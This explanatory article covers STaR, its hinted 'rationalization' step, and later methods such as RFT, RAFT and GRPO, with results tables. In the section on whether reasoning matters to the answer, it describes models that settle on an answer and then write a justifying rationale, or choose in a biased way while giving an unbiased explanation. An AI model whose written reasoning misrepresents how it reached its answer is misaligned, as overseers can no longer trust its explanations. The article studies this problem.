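# STaR and Quiet-STaR: training language models on their own successful reasoning

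## How does STaR train a model on its own reasoning?

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trains a language model on reasoning that the model itself has written. A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model work through thousands of questions in writing, trained it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the procedure with the improved model. Quiet-STaR, which followed in 2024, extends the idea from questions with known answers to ordinary text. STaR is also an early method related to the reinforcement learning now used to train reasoning models.

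### The problem in 2022

By early 2022 it was fairly clear that language models do better on hard questions if they write out the steps before answering. Researchers call these steps a rationale, or a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got this effect without any training. They used a few-shot prompt, which puts a handful of worked examples before the question to show the model what to produce. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. When the example gave only the answer, 11, the model also gave only an answer to the next question, about a cafeteria's apples, and got it wrong. It wrote out its steps and got the apples right after the example was changed to explain that two cans of three make six and that five plus six make eleven. With eight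 such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

Wei and colleagues found that writing a rationale before answering improved results only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical rationales and did worse than when they answered directly.

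The other route was fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on rationales requires a set of rationales to train on. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations from people for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This is expensive, and nobody could repeat it for every interesting kind of problem. Templates can generate rationales automatically, but mostly for problems whose general solution is already known.

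Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone avoided all this. It trained the model to answer without reasoning first, and given a large dataset, it usually worked much better than few-shot prompting with rationales.

### The loop

STaR needs a trained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that include rationales. One round goes like this:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each training question and have the model write one rationale and one answer.
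2. Keep the rationale if its final answer matches the known correct one, and throw it away otherwise. This rule is the answer filter.
3. Go back to the questions the model missed, show it the correct answer, and ask for a rationale again (the authors call this rationalization).
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Start the next round with the newly trained model writing the rationales, and stop when accuracy no longer rises.

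STaR assumes that reasoning which reaches the right answer is generally better than reasoning which does not, and nobody reads the rationales to check. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic word problems, because a model is unlikely to reach the right number by accident. Wei and colleagues read 50 rationales with correct final answers that LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, had written for GSM8K, and found 48 of them sound. The assumption is less safe for multiple-choice questions, where a model can more easily guess the right answer.

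The model writes its rationales by greedy decoding, which means it always takes the most probable next token, so each question yields one fixed output. An alternative is to add randomness, sample several rationales per question and keep those that reach the right answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried this in place of step 3 and got worse models. More attempts give the model more chances to reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and training on bad reasoning makes it worse at reasoning. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless. Most of STaR's successors sample several rationales anyway, but *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which re-ran STaR and several variants on newer models, did not find that accuracy reliably rose with the number of samples.

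In step 4, each round fine-tunes the original model, not the one from the previous round. The previous round's model writes the rationales for the new round and is then discarded, so improvement passes between rounds only through that text. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples instead of something that applies to new ones. Overfitting is a reasonable concern when a model trains repeatedly on its own writing, but they seem to have been too cautious. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, continuing from the previous round's model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% and took about 16% less computation.

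### CommonsenseQA in numbers

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, because its weights and training code were public and it was just about large enough to write useful rationales. They took 9,741 training questions from CommonsenseQA, each with five answer options. A typical question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. In the worked example, the rationale is that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout, so the answer is the grocery cart.

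Before any training, GPT-J with the ten worked examples answered 36.6% of held-out questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, the first pass through the filter kept roughly 3,600 rationales. By the final round, the model produced rationales that passed the filter for 78.2% of the training questions, or about 7,620, without seeing the answer. The second try, with the answer shown, added another 8.5%, or about 830. The remaining 1,300 or so questions contributed nothing to the final training set.

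The filter also skews training toward easy questions, because it can keep only what the model already gets right. Koh and colleagues found that, over ten rounds on a set of science questions, the easier questions entered training 10 to 13 times and the harder ones once or twice.

STaR trained for 40 steps in the first round and increased the number by 20% each round, because starting slowly produced better models in the end. On GSM8K, it capped the number at 7,912 steps, reached in the thirtieth round. STaR also kept the worked examples in front of the questions during fine-tuning. Without them, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 69.9% for full STaR and from 68.8% to 60.9% for the loop without the second try, which is hardly better than fine-tuning on answers alone.

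### What it achieved

The results below all come from Zelikman and colleagues and all start from GPT-J.

| Task | Few-shot prompt with rationales | Fine-tuning on answers alone | Full STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Addition, 1 to 5 digits | under 1% on two-digit sums, near zero on longer ones | 76.3% | 89.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

The CommonsenseQA figure drew the most attention because GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, had reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. LaMDA got 55.6% with a few-shot prompt that included rationales. STaR's figure is slightly flattering because it is the best result from the run and was measured on the 1,221 development questions. The official test set was not public.

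For addition, the rationale follows a fixed format, adding the digits in pairs from right to left and noting each carry. One round of training raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. In another experiment, longer numbers were introduced partway through training, and the model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums although it had never trained on any.

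STaR's least impressive result was on GSM8K. Accuracy nearly doubled, but the trained model still got about nine in ten problems wrong, and only 28.7% of the training questions ever yielded a usable rationale.

Later models score much higher than this. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports GSM8K scores from 30.0% to 84.5% for twelve models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, not fine-tuned for conversation. *No Second Run* (2026) reports 92.8% for a somewhat larger model of the same kind. On CommonsenseQA, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 88.2%, about level with the human score of 89%.

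STaR's advantage over other ways of training the same model could still hold, but the newer evidence is mixed. Koh and colleagues repeated the CommonsenseQA experiment with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on answers gave 71.8% and STaR gave 72.2%, using about 120 times the computation. STaR's lead had shrunk from 12.5 points to 0.4. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, STaR was 3 points behind. But it led by 22 points on causal puzzles and, with Qwen 2.5 3B, by 15 points on GSM8K (76.0% against 61.0%). These results roughly fit the idea that writing out reasoning helps on problems that take several steps to solve.

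Results on questions about images are similar. *Through the Lens of Contrast* (2026) applied plain STaR to a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text. Scores rose on three benchmarks and fell on three, for an average change of −0.1 points.

### Whether the rationales were any good

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model's reasoning has improved, so Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to compare explanations. They used 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with the few-shot prompt and after STaR training (in the version without the second try). For each question, crowdworkers saw three explanations in random order, one from the few-shot prompt, one from the STaR model, and one written by a person and taken from Rajani and colleagues' collection. Each crowdworker ranked the explanations for ten questions by how well they justified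 the answer. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the few-shot one than the reverse (p = .039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one (p < .001).

The second number is less impressive than it sounds, because crowdworkers had written many of the human explanations carelessly. For a question about the opposite of remembering, the human explanation was "Health complications", and in one version of the collection the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues said they were not claiming human-level rationales. The comparison with few-shot prompting is more informative, but it rests on 200 rankings and a p-value not far below the usual cutoff of .05.

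It also covers only questions that both versions of the model answered correctly, and a correct answer can follow from poor reasoning. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The STaR model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. The answer filter keeps this rationale because the final answer is correct.

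### What the model must already be able to do

Random guessing passes the filter 20% of the time on questions with five options and 50% of the time on questions with two. Simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, pass about 30% of the time with five options. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that many poor rationales get through when chance performance is high, and that they had no way to screen them out.

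The STaR paper states another limit: the model must do better than chance before the first round of training, or the filter will have nothing useful to keep. GPT-2, an older and smaller model from OpenAI, could not start improving even on addition.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of how good the starting model has to be. In its simplest case, a problem has two steps with two possible outcomes each. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.6, it gets both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Two errors cancel out and give the correct answer, so the filter keeps those rationales too, and 69% of the rationales it keeps (36/52) are sound. A model that learns exactly from them will get each step right with probability 0.69 in the next round, then 0.84, then 0.96. Rationales with two errors become rare even though the filter never rejects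 them. If the model starts at 0.5 instead, sound and unsound rationales survive in equal numbers, and it stays at 0.5.

More generally, let δ measure how far a step has moved from guessing (δ = 0) toward certainty (δ = 1). In the two-step case, one round turns δ₁ and δ₂ into the same new value for both steps:

δ′ = (δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂)

If one of them is zero, δ′ equals the other, so the weaker step improves. If both are zero, neither improves. Chang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of steps, which is that the model must beat random guessing at every step, with at most one exception.

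The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that each step depends only on the one before it and that training reproduces the kept examples exactly. It also leaves out the second try. Still, experiments on small tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary mostly agreed with the proof. The researchers wiped GPT-2's weights and retrained it on examples with a chosen rate of error. The loop came close to perfect accuracy when the model started at chance on one step, but not when it started at chance on two. So a model as small as GPT-2 can run the loop on an easy enough task if it starts with the right partial skills.

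Size is a poor guide to those skills in newer models as well. None of the STaR variants that Koh and colleagues tried on GSM8K improved Llama 3.2 3B, while Qwen 2.5 3B, a model of similar size, improved readily. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a similar gap when they trained the same two models with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's rationales already included checks of intermediate results and changes of approach after a dead end, and Llama's mostly did not. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up, even if every example ended in a wrong answer. A starting model apparently needs useful reasoning habits at least as much as it needs some correct answers.

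Some evidence suggests that a model can start with no correct answers, though not by filtering answers. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) took programming tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 attempts, and trained the model on its own written reviews of those failures. After 40 updates, the model solved one task in 1.75% of attempts and another in 3.29%.

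## Does showing the model the answer produce good reasoning?

The result depends on the model and on how it uses the answer. Rationalization, in which STaR shows the model the answer and has it try again, modestly helped GPT-J in 2022. In 2026, a much stronger model got considerably worse at maths after training on reasoning it had written with the answer in view.

### How the second try works

Without the second try, STaR trains the model only on questions it already answers correctly. Once the model solves no new questions in a round, the next training set is much like the last one and progress stops. The model could probably learn the most from the questions it hasn't solved, but a failed attempt adds nothing to the training set.

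Rationalization avoids this by showing the model the answer. On CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues put the word "CORRECT" next to the right option and had GPT-J write a rationale in the usual style. On addition problems, they put the correct sum before the space for the working. The answer filter still applies, so they keep only rationales that end in the right answer. Because the model won't have the hint at test time, they delete it and add the question, rationale and answer to the training set as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

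In symbols, let x be the question, y the correct answer and r a rationale. On the first try the model's rationale comes from p(r | x), and on the second it comes from p(r | x, y), which Zelikman and colleagues thought might be a better place to search. Bayes' rule relates the two:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

The right-hand side is larger for rationales that the model might have written anyway and that make the correct answer likely. Sampling many times without a hint and keeping only the successes would produce the same rationales, but this is slow when p(y | x), the chance of success, is small.

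A model continues the text of its prompt rather than applying Bayes' rule to it. When the prompt includes the answer as a hint, the model can write a rationale that doesn't lead to the answer and still finish correctly by copying the hint.

### What the hint added in 2022

On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 68.8% without the hinted second try and 72.5% with it, a difference of about 45 questions out of 1,221. The share of training questions with a usable rationale rose from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of that increase came directly from hinted rationales and half from questions the model could now answer without a hint, so some of what it learned from the hinted rationales apparently carried over.

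The hint mattered more, adding 9 points, when the researchers left the worked examples out of fine-tuning.

GSM8K accuracy was 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, a difference of only about eight test problems, and the run with hints had ten more rounds. Zelikman and colleagues don't count this as a substantial improvement. The hints had little effect because they supplied rationales for just 0.5% of the training problems, about 37 in all. Even when GPT-J was shown the answer, it could rarely write working that ended in it. In the final round on CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the model reached the correct answer with a hint on about 39% of the questions it had missed without one.

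Hints helped most clearly on addition. With them, the model learned sums of several lengths at once, though not equally well, whereas without them it did poorly on sums of each length until it was good at the next shorter length.

Zelikman and colleagues rejected random sampling as a substitute for hints. At temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, it did worse than the loop with no second try, and it was slow because ten samples take about ten times as long as one. Their main objection was that it lets in bad reasoning, but this applies to hints too, since a model that can see the answer doesn't need good reasoning to reach it.

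### What the answer filter lets through

Some rationales assume their conclusion. One question describes a singer whose foot gets caught on a wire and asks what small thing he had. The model wrote that the answer must be something that would cause the singer to stumble, and concluded that the answer was "stumble".

Other rationales argue for an option other than the hinted one. In one question, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the model must choose where he might have been. It writes that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then copies the hint and concludes that the answer is the train station. CommonsenseQA lists the train station as correct, although the airport is also an option and seems the better answer.

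The Billy example comes from experiments in which the researchers left some hints in the training examples to stop the model from getting worse at rationalization. The model learned that the marked option was always right. STaR normally removes the hints, so this case may make the problem look worse than it was. But GPT-J made the same kind of mistake before any training. In one of ten randomly sampled hinted rationales, it gave a reason for "capital city" and then picked "center of town", and in three others it gave no reason. Zelikman and colleagues thought some of these rationales looked more like template-matching than reasoning.

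The filter also lets some flawed reasoning through on word problems. When STaR's solution to a GSM8K problem had far fewer steps than the human one, the model had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. But some of the short solutions were valid. In one problem, a delivery man has 180 bottles of three kinds and drops off half of each kind. The human solution takes seven steps to find how many bottles he drops off, while the model just halved 180.

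### A controlled test

None of this shows whether training on hinted rationales makes a model worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* by comparing two training sets that differed only in whether the model writing the rationales had seen the answer and been told to reason toward it.

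They used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that already scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model wrote rationales for 935 maths problems under each of two prompts, one that gave only the problem and one that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only rationales with correct final answers, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same settings. They repeated the training with three random seeds and averaged the results. They also ran a version of the experiment on programming problems, with a reference solution as the hint.

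| Test | Trained on unaided rationales | Trained on rationales written with the answer shown | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 9.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice, general knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice, science) | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

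The loss was generally larger on harder problems. Within MATH-500, it was zero at the easiest level and about 20 points at the two hardest. The two multiple-choice differences are small enough to be noise.

The hinted rationales were also shorter, but their length doesn't explain the loss. When the researchers cut the unaided rationales to the same lengths and trained on those, the model still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

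The important factor seems to be how early the answer appears. The model stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of hinted rationales and 27% of unaided ones. Training on only the hinted rationales with an early answer gave 64.2% on MATH-500, and training on the rest gave 86.2%. Unaided rationales for the same two groups of problems gave 94.0% and 94.8%, so the gap didn't come from the problems themselves. When the researchers deleted the single line in which each early-answer rationale first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

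A model trained on rationales written with the answer shown practises explaining an answer it already has, but at test time it must find the answer itself. It wrote longer solutions than the model trained on rationales written without the answer, and it failed to produce an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model.

Seeing the answer did little harm by itself, and most of the damage came from asking the model to reason toward a known answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the model lost 4.3 points on MATH-500 instead of 16.2. Two more neutral instructions reduced the loss to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

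The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested. It was larger for models that were more likely to state the answer early when they could see it (r = 0.96).

TRICE, an earlier training method from 2023, treats the rationale as a hidden variable to infer, in order to correct the bias that comes from conditioning on the answer. Lee and colleagues add that this bias does harm even when every rationale passes the answer filter.

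### Why STaR still gained from hints

The lack of a loss on multiple-choice tests fits STaR's result on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. This explains why the hints did no harm there, but not why they helped. They more likely helped by adding questions that GPT-J couldn't answer without them. The main test by Lee and colleagues couldn't show this benefit, because it used only problems that Qwen3-8B could also solve without hints.

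In a second test, closer to STaR, the model saw the answer only for problems it had failed. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 after training on solutions it had found unaided, and 91.2% after training on those plus the solutions it produced after seeing the answer. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the scores were 92.2% and 90.7%. That model started at 79.6%, so it improved a great deal both ways, but more when trained only on its unaided solutions.

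Even this test used many more hinted rationales than STaR did. They made up 46% of the training set for Qwen3-8B and 28% for the DeepSeek model. In STaR's final training sets, the share was about 10% on CommonsenseQA and under 2% on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is therefore almost no evidence about whether hints are harmful on word problems.

Addition is the hardest case to explain, because it takes several steps and hints still clearly helped. The fixed format may explain why they helped. The model has to write out each pair of digits and each carry, so it has little opportunity to state the answer first and then justify it.

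Rationalization seems reasonable for a weak model that misses many questions and writes short rationales, but it seems like a bad choice for a strong model that writes long derivations, at least if it is prompted to reason toward the answer.

### Partial solutions as hints

Hints seem to work better when they give the model the start of a solution rather than the final answer. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) have the model try each problem unaided first. If every attempt fails, the model gets the opening of a worked solution on the next pass through the data, and a longer part if it keeps failing. The hint shrinks again once the model succeeds unaided. A guided solution is used for training only if it scores higher than all the unaided attempts, and as in STaR, the training example leaves out the hint.

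This supplements GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, GRPO has nothing to compare. Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds with probability p and a guided one with probability s. With K unaided attempts and G guided ones, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^G

If an unaided attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and a guided attempt succeeds 10% of the time, four attempts of each kind produce at least one success about 35% of the time. Eight unaided attempts do so 0.8% of the time. Guidance helps to find a correct answer whenever a guided attempt is more likely to succeed than an unaided one.

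The most dramatic result comes from a simulation that used a simple set of adjustable probabilities in place of a language model. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the simulated model started with a 1 in 16 chance of getting each one right, so it would get all four right about once in 65,000 attempts. After three passes through the training data, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 0.0% of new hard problems, while the model trained with GRPO and partial hints solved 99.5%. The hint method accepted only about seven guided solutions per run, which was enough because the same decisions came up in many problems.

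Two variations did much worse. In the first, the researchers trained on guided attempts without checking whether they were correct, and some of the worked solutions contained deliberate errors. Accuracy on new hard problems was 12.8%. In the second, they always showed the full solution, including the answer. The model reached 71% on the hard training problems but 1% on new ones, the same as guessing, because it had learned the answers to particular problems instead of how to solve them.

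The gains were smaller with a real model, but still considerable. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 19.7% on four maths benchmarks after GRPO and 26.8% after GRPO with partial hints. It is unclear from these averages how much of the gain came from problems the model had never solved alone.

Partial hints don't fix the answer filter either. One problem is to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. In a guided solution that got full marks, the model brings in perfect numbers, which are irrelevant, and multiplies 4 by 9 without justification. It then correctly counts nine factors of 36, but never checks whether a smaller square works.

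### Whether the reasoning matters to the answer

A rationale can be sensible and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a model could settle on an answer immediately and then write a rationale to justify it. It could even choose in a biased way and give an unbiased explanation. They point out that STaR beats training on answers alone, which suggests that writing the rationale does help. This argument is fair for GPT-J but much weaker for Llama 3.2 3B, where STaR barely beat answer-only training on CommonsenseQA.

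Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The method differs from STaR, but neither it nor STaR's answer filter checks the reasoning itself.

They measured the reasoning's causal importance and its sufficiency. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If cutting the reasoning short makes no difference, the answer was effectively settled by that point. To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning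 counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, the final answer ended up depending very little on the reasoning. On some matrix manipulation tasks, for example, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On tasks where at least one was high, training with reasoning scored 18 points higher. So the reasoning helped on some tasks and contributed little on others, and you can't tell which from the final score alone.

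This seems fixable. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero and fine-tuned the model on 64 reasoning examples from a stronger model before applying the same reinforcement learning. Causal importance was then about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy was higher. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without those examples, and accuracy stayed about the same.

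Training only on successes could also make a model overconfident, because it never sees its mistakes labelled as mistakes. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue that STaR has this effect, but their results are mixed. They asked models whether their answers were correct and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a set of competition maths problems, STaR widened the gap from 0.093 to 0.273 for Qwen3 4B, but narrowed it slightly for Qwen3 8B and barely changed it for Llama 3 8B. On GSM8K, STaR narrowed the gap for Qwen3 4B from 0.364 to 0.099.

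## How much of today's reinforcement learning for reasoning was already in STaR?

STaR already had the basic idea of today's reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model reasons in its own words, only the final answer is checked, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. But STaR had no way to learn from failed attempts, and it collected new attempts only once per round. How much either difference matters is still unclear. Little public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, grew out of STaR.

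### The answer filter as a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score (the reward), and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models.

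A policy-gradient method estimates how small changes to the model's parameters would affect the average reward, then moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that STaR, without the hinted second try, is roughly a method of this kind. Suppose a question x has the correct answer y, and the model writes a rationale r and an answer ŷ with probability p(r, ŷ | x). Let the reward 1[ŷ = y] be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward, summed over everything the model might write, is

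J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) × 1[ŷ = y]

Wrong answers add nothing to the sum, so J is just the model's chance of answering correctly. To raise it, take the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Only p depends on them, and the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σ p(r, ŷ | x) × 1[ŷ = y] × ∇log p(r, ŷ | x)

The gradient of expected reward is an average over the model's own outputs, so you can estimate it by sampling. Each correct sample contributes ∇log p, the direction that makes that sample more probable, and each wrong sample contributes zero. Fine-tuning on a rationale also follows ∇log p. So if you sample some rationales, discard those with wrong answers and take one fine-tuning step on the rest, you have done a step of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which dates from 1992.

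STaR only approximates a policy-gradient method. It uses greedy decoding, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy but biases which rationales the model explores. A question that random sampling would solve 40% of the time should contribute to 40% of draws, but under greedy decoding it contributes either every time or never. STaR also takes many training steps on one batch of rationales, although the model changes after the first step and would no longer write quite the same ones. Each round then restarts from the original model, so updates don't build up in the parameters from round to round as they do in an ordinary policy-gradient method.

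The second try, in which the model is given the answer as a hint, fits the derivation less well because the model can see the answer when it writes the rationale. In his talk *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, Goodman (2024), one of STaR's authors, compared this step to importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to represent another. STaR leaves out the reweighting. Goodman's group tried adding it and saw no benefit, because the weights were so extreme that the best rationale received nearly all the weight.

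*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) compared STaR with REINFORCE and GRPO on a toy problem. A small model had to find the product of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of its initial training examples showed the running product after every number, and the rest gave only the answer. After this training, the model's greedy answers were short and no better than guesses. All three methods then quickly brought it to 100% accuracy with full-length working, except that STaR was unstable when it used a high sampling temperature and a reward for the final answer only. The researchers attributed this instability to the rarity of useful rewards and the lack of negative ones.

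The answer filter is enough to explain why the solutions got longer. In this example, long solutions are nearly always right, and short ones are right half the time. If 25% of the model's solutions are long, then 40% of its correct solutions are long. A model that learns to match those correct solutions exactly will write long solutions 40% of the time in the next round, then 57%, then 73%. Reasoning models also write more as reinforcement learning goes on, and this example shows that a filter like STaR's is enough to produce that growth.

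### From expert iteration to GRPO

Zelikman and colleagues said STaR was inspired in part by expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method that Anthony, Tian and Barber published in 2017. In that method, a fast "apprentice" plays a game against itself, learns to imitate a slower and stronger "expert", and then replaces the expert for the next round. In STaR, the answer check serves as the expert, but it never improves because the known answers stay the same.

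*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) groups STaR with several later methods that also train a model on its own checked outputs. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT, 2023) samples many rationales per question instead of one and adds the correct ones to the training data. ReST (2023) alternates between sampling a batch of outputs from the current model and improving the model on that fixed batch with reinforcement learning. ReST-EM reduces this to a few rounds of sampling, filtering on a right-or-wrong signal, and fine-tuning. V-STaR (2024) trains a second model on both correct and incorrect solutions and uses it to choose among several candidate answers at test time.

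GRPO puts the failures into the training of the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, a standard method that needs a second model, often of similar size, to predict rewards. GRPO instead compares each output with others for the same question. If the outputs get rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, output i gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

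Suppose the model tries a question eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. STaR-style filtering would give the correct attempts a weight of 1 and the wrong ones 0.

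| Correct attempts out of 8 | Filter: correct | Filter: wrong | GRPO: correct | GRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO gives a large weight to a rare success on a hard question and no weight to questions that the model always gets right, whereas STaR's filter keeps those in the training data. With either method, the model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong on every attempt, unless it is given a hint.

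GRPO also samples from the current model far more often than STaR does. In its simplest form, it draws new outputs for every update. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, describes a compromise in which each batch of 8,192 outputs is used for 16 updates. Over 10,400 updates, DeepSeek drew 650 fresh batches, compared with 16 rounds in STaR's addition experiment. DeepSeek therefore reused old samples, as STaR did, but GRPO limits the effect of outputs whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

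### How much the differences matter

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on correct samples worked surprisingly well. It used RAFT, which is close to STaR but samples several answers per question (four in these experiments), continues training from the current model and gives no hints. Using a pool of about 860,000 maths problems, RAFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. Adding GRPO's safeguard for old samples brought RAFT to 56.1%, still training only on correct answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, the scores were 25.9% for RAFT, 27.6% for RAFT with the safeguard and 28.4% for GRPO.

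In this experiment, most of RAFT's disadvantage came from how it handled old samples, but training on wrong answers seemed to help later in training. The improved version of RAFT learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. By then, the outputs of the RAFT model, which was trained only on successes, had become much less varied, so it had fewer new approaches to learn from.

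Training on wrong answers can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tried plain REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and on Llama it scored 24.2%, worse than RAFT. Of the changes they tried, dropping questions on which every attempt had failed helped most. GRPO does this automatically, since the weights on those questions are all zero. Some of GRPO's success therefore comes from filtering, though it filters out questions, whereas STaR filters out rationales.

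Goodman described a similar comparison in his talk. His group took a model that had learned to search for solutions to a number game and trained it further, once with STaR and once with a method that updates the model continuously. Both methods improved the model slightly, by about the same amount, before progress stopped. He suspected that the models needed to explore more aggressively, but had no proof.

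Chaudhry's experiment is less favourable to filtering. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on synthetic counting problems. One problem asks the model to take the even numbers from 3 to 51 that are divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of the squares, and find the median. In the main comparison, GRPO and RFT trained on the same 73 problems, all of which the original model could solve sometimes but not always. RFT used one round of sampling from the original model, while a third version repeated RFT for three rounds, sampling each time from the latest model.

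| Method | Greedy decoding | Average of 8 random samples | At least one success in 64 attempts (pass@64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

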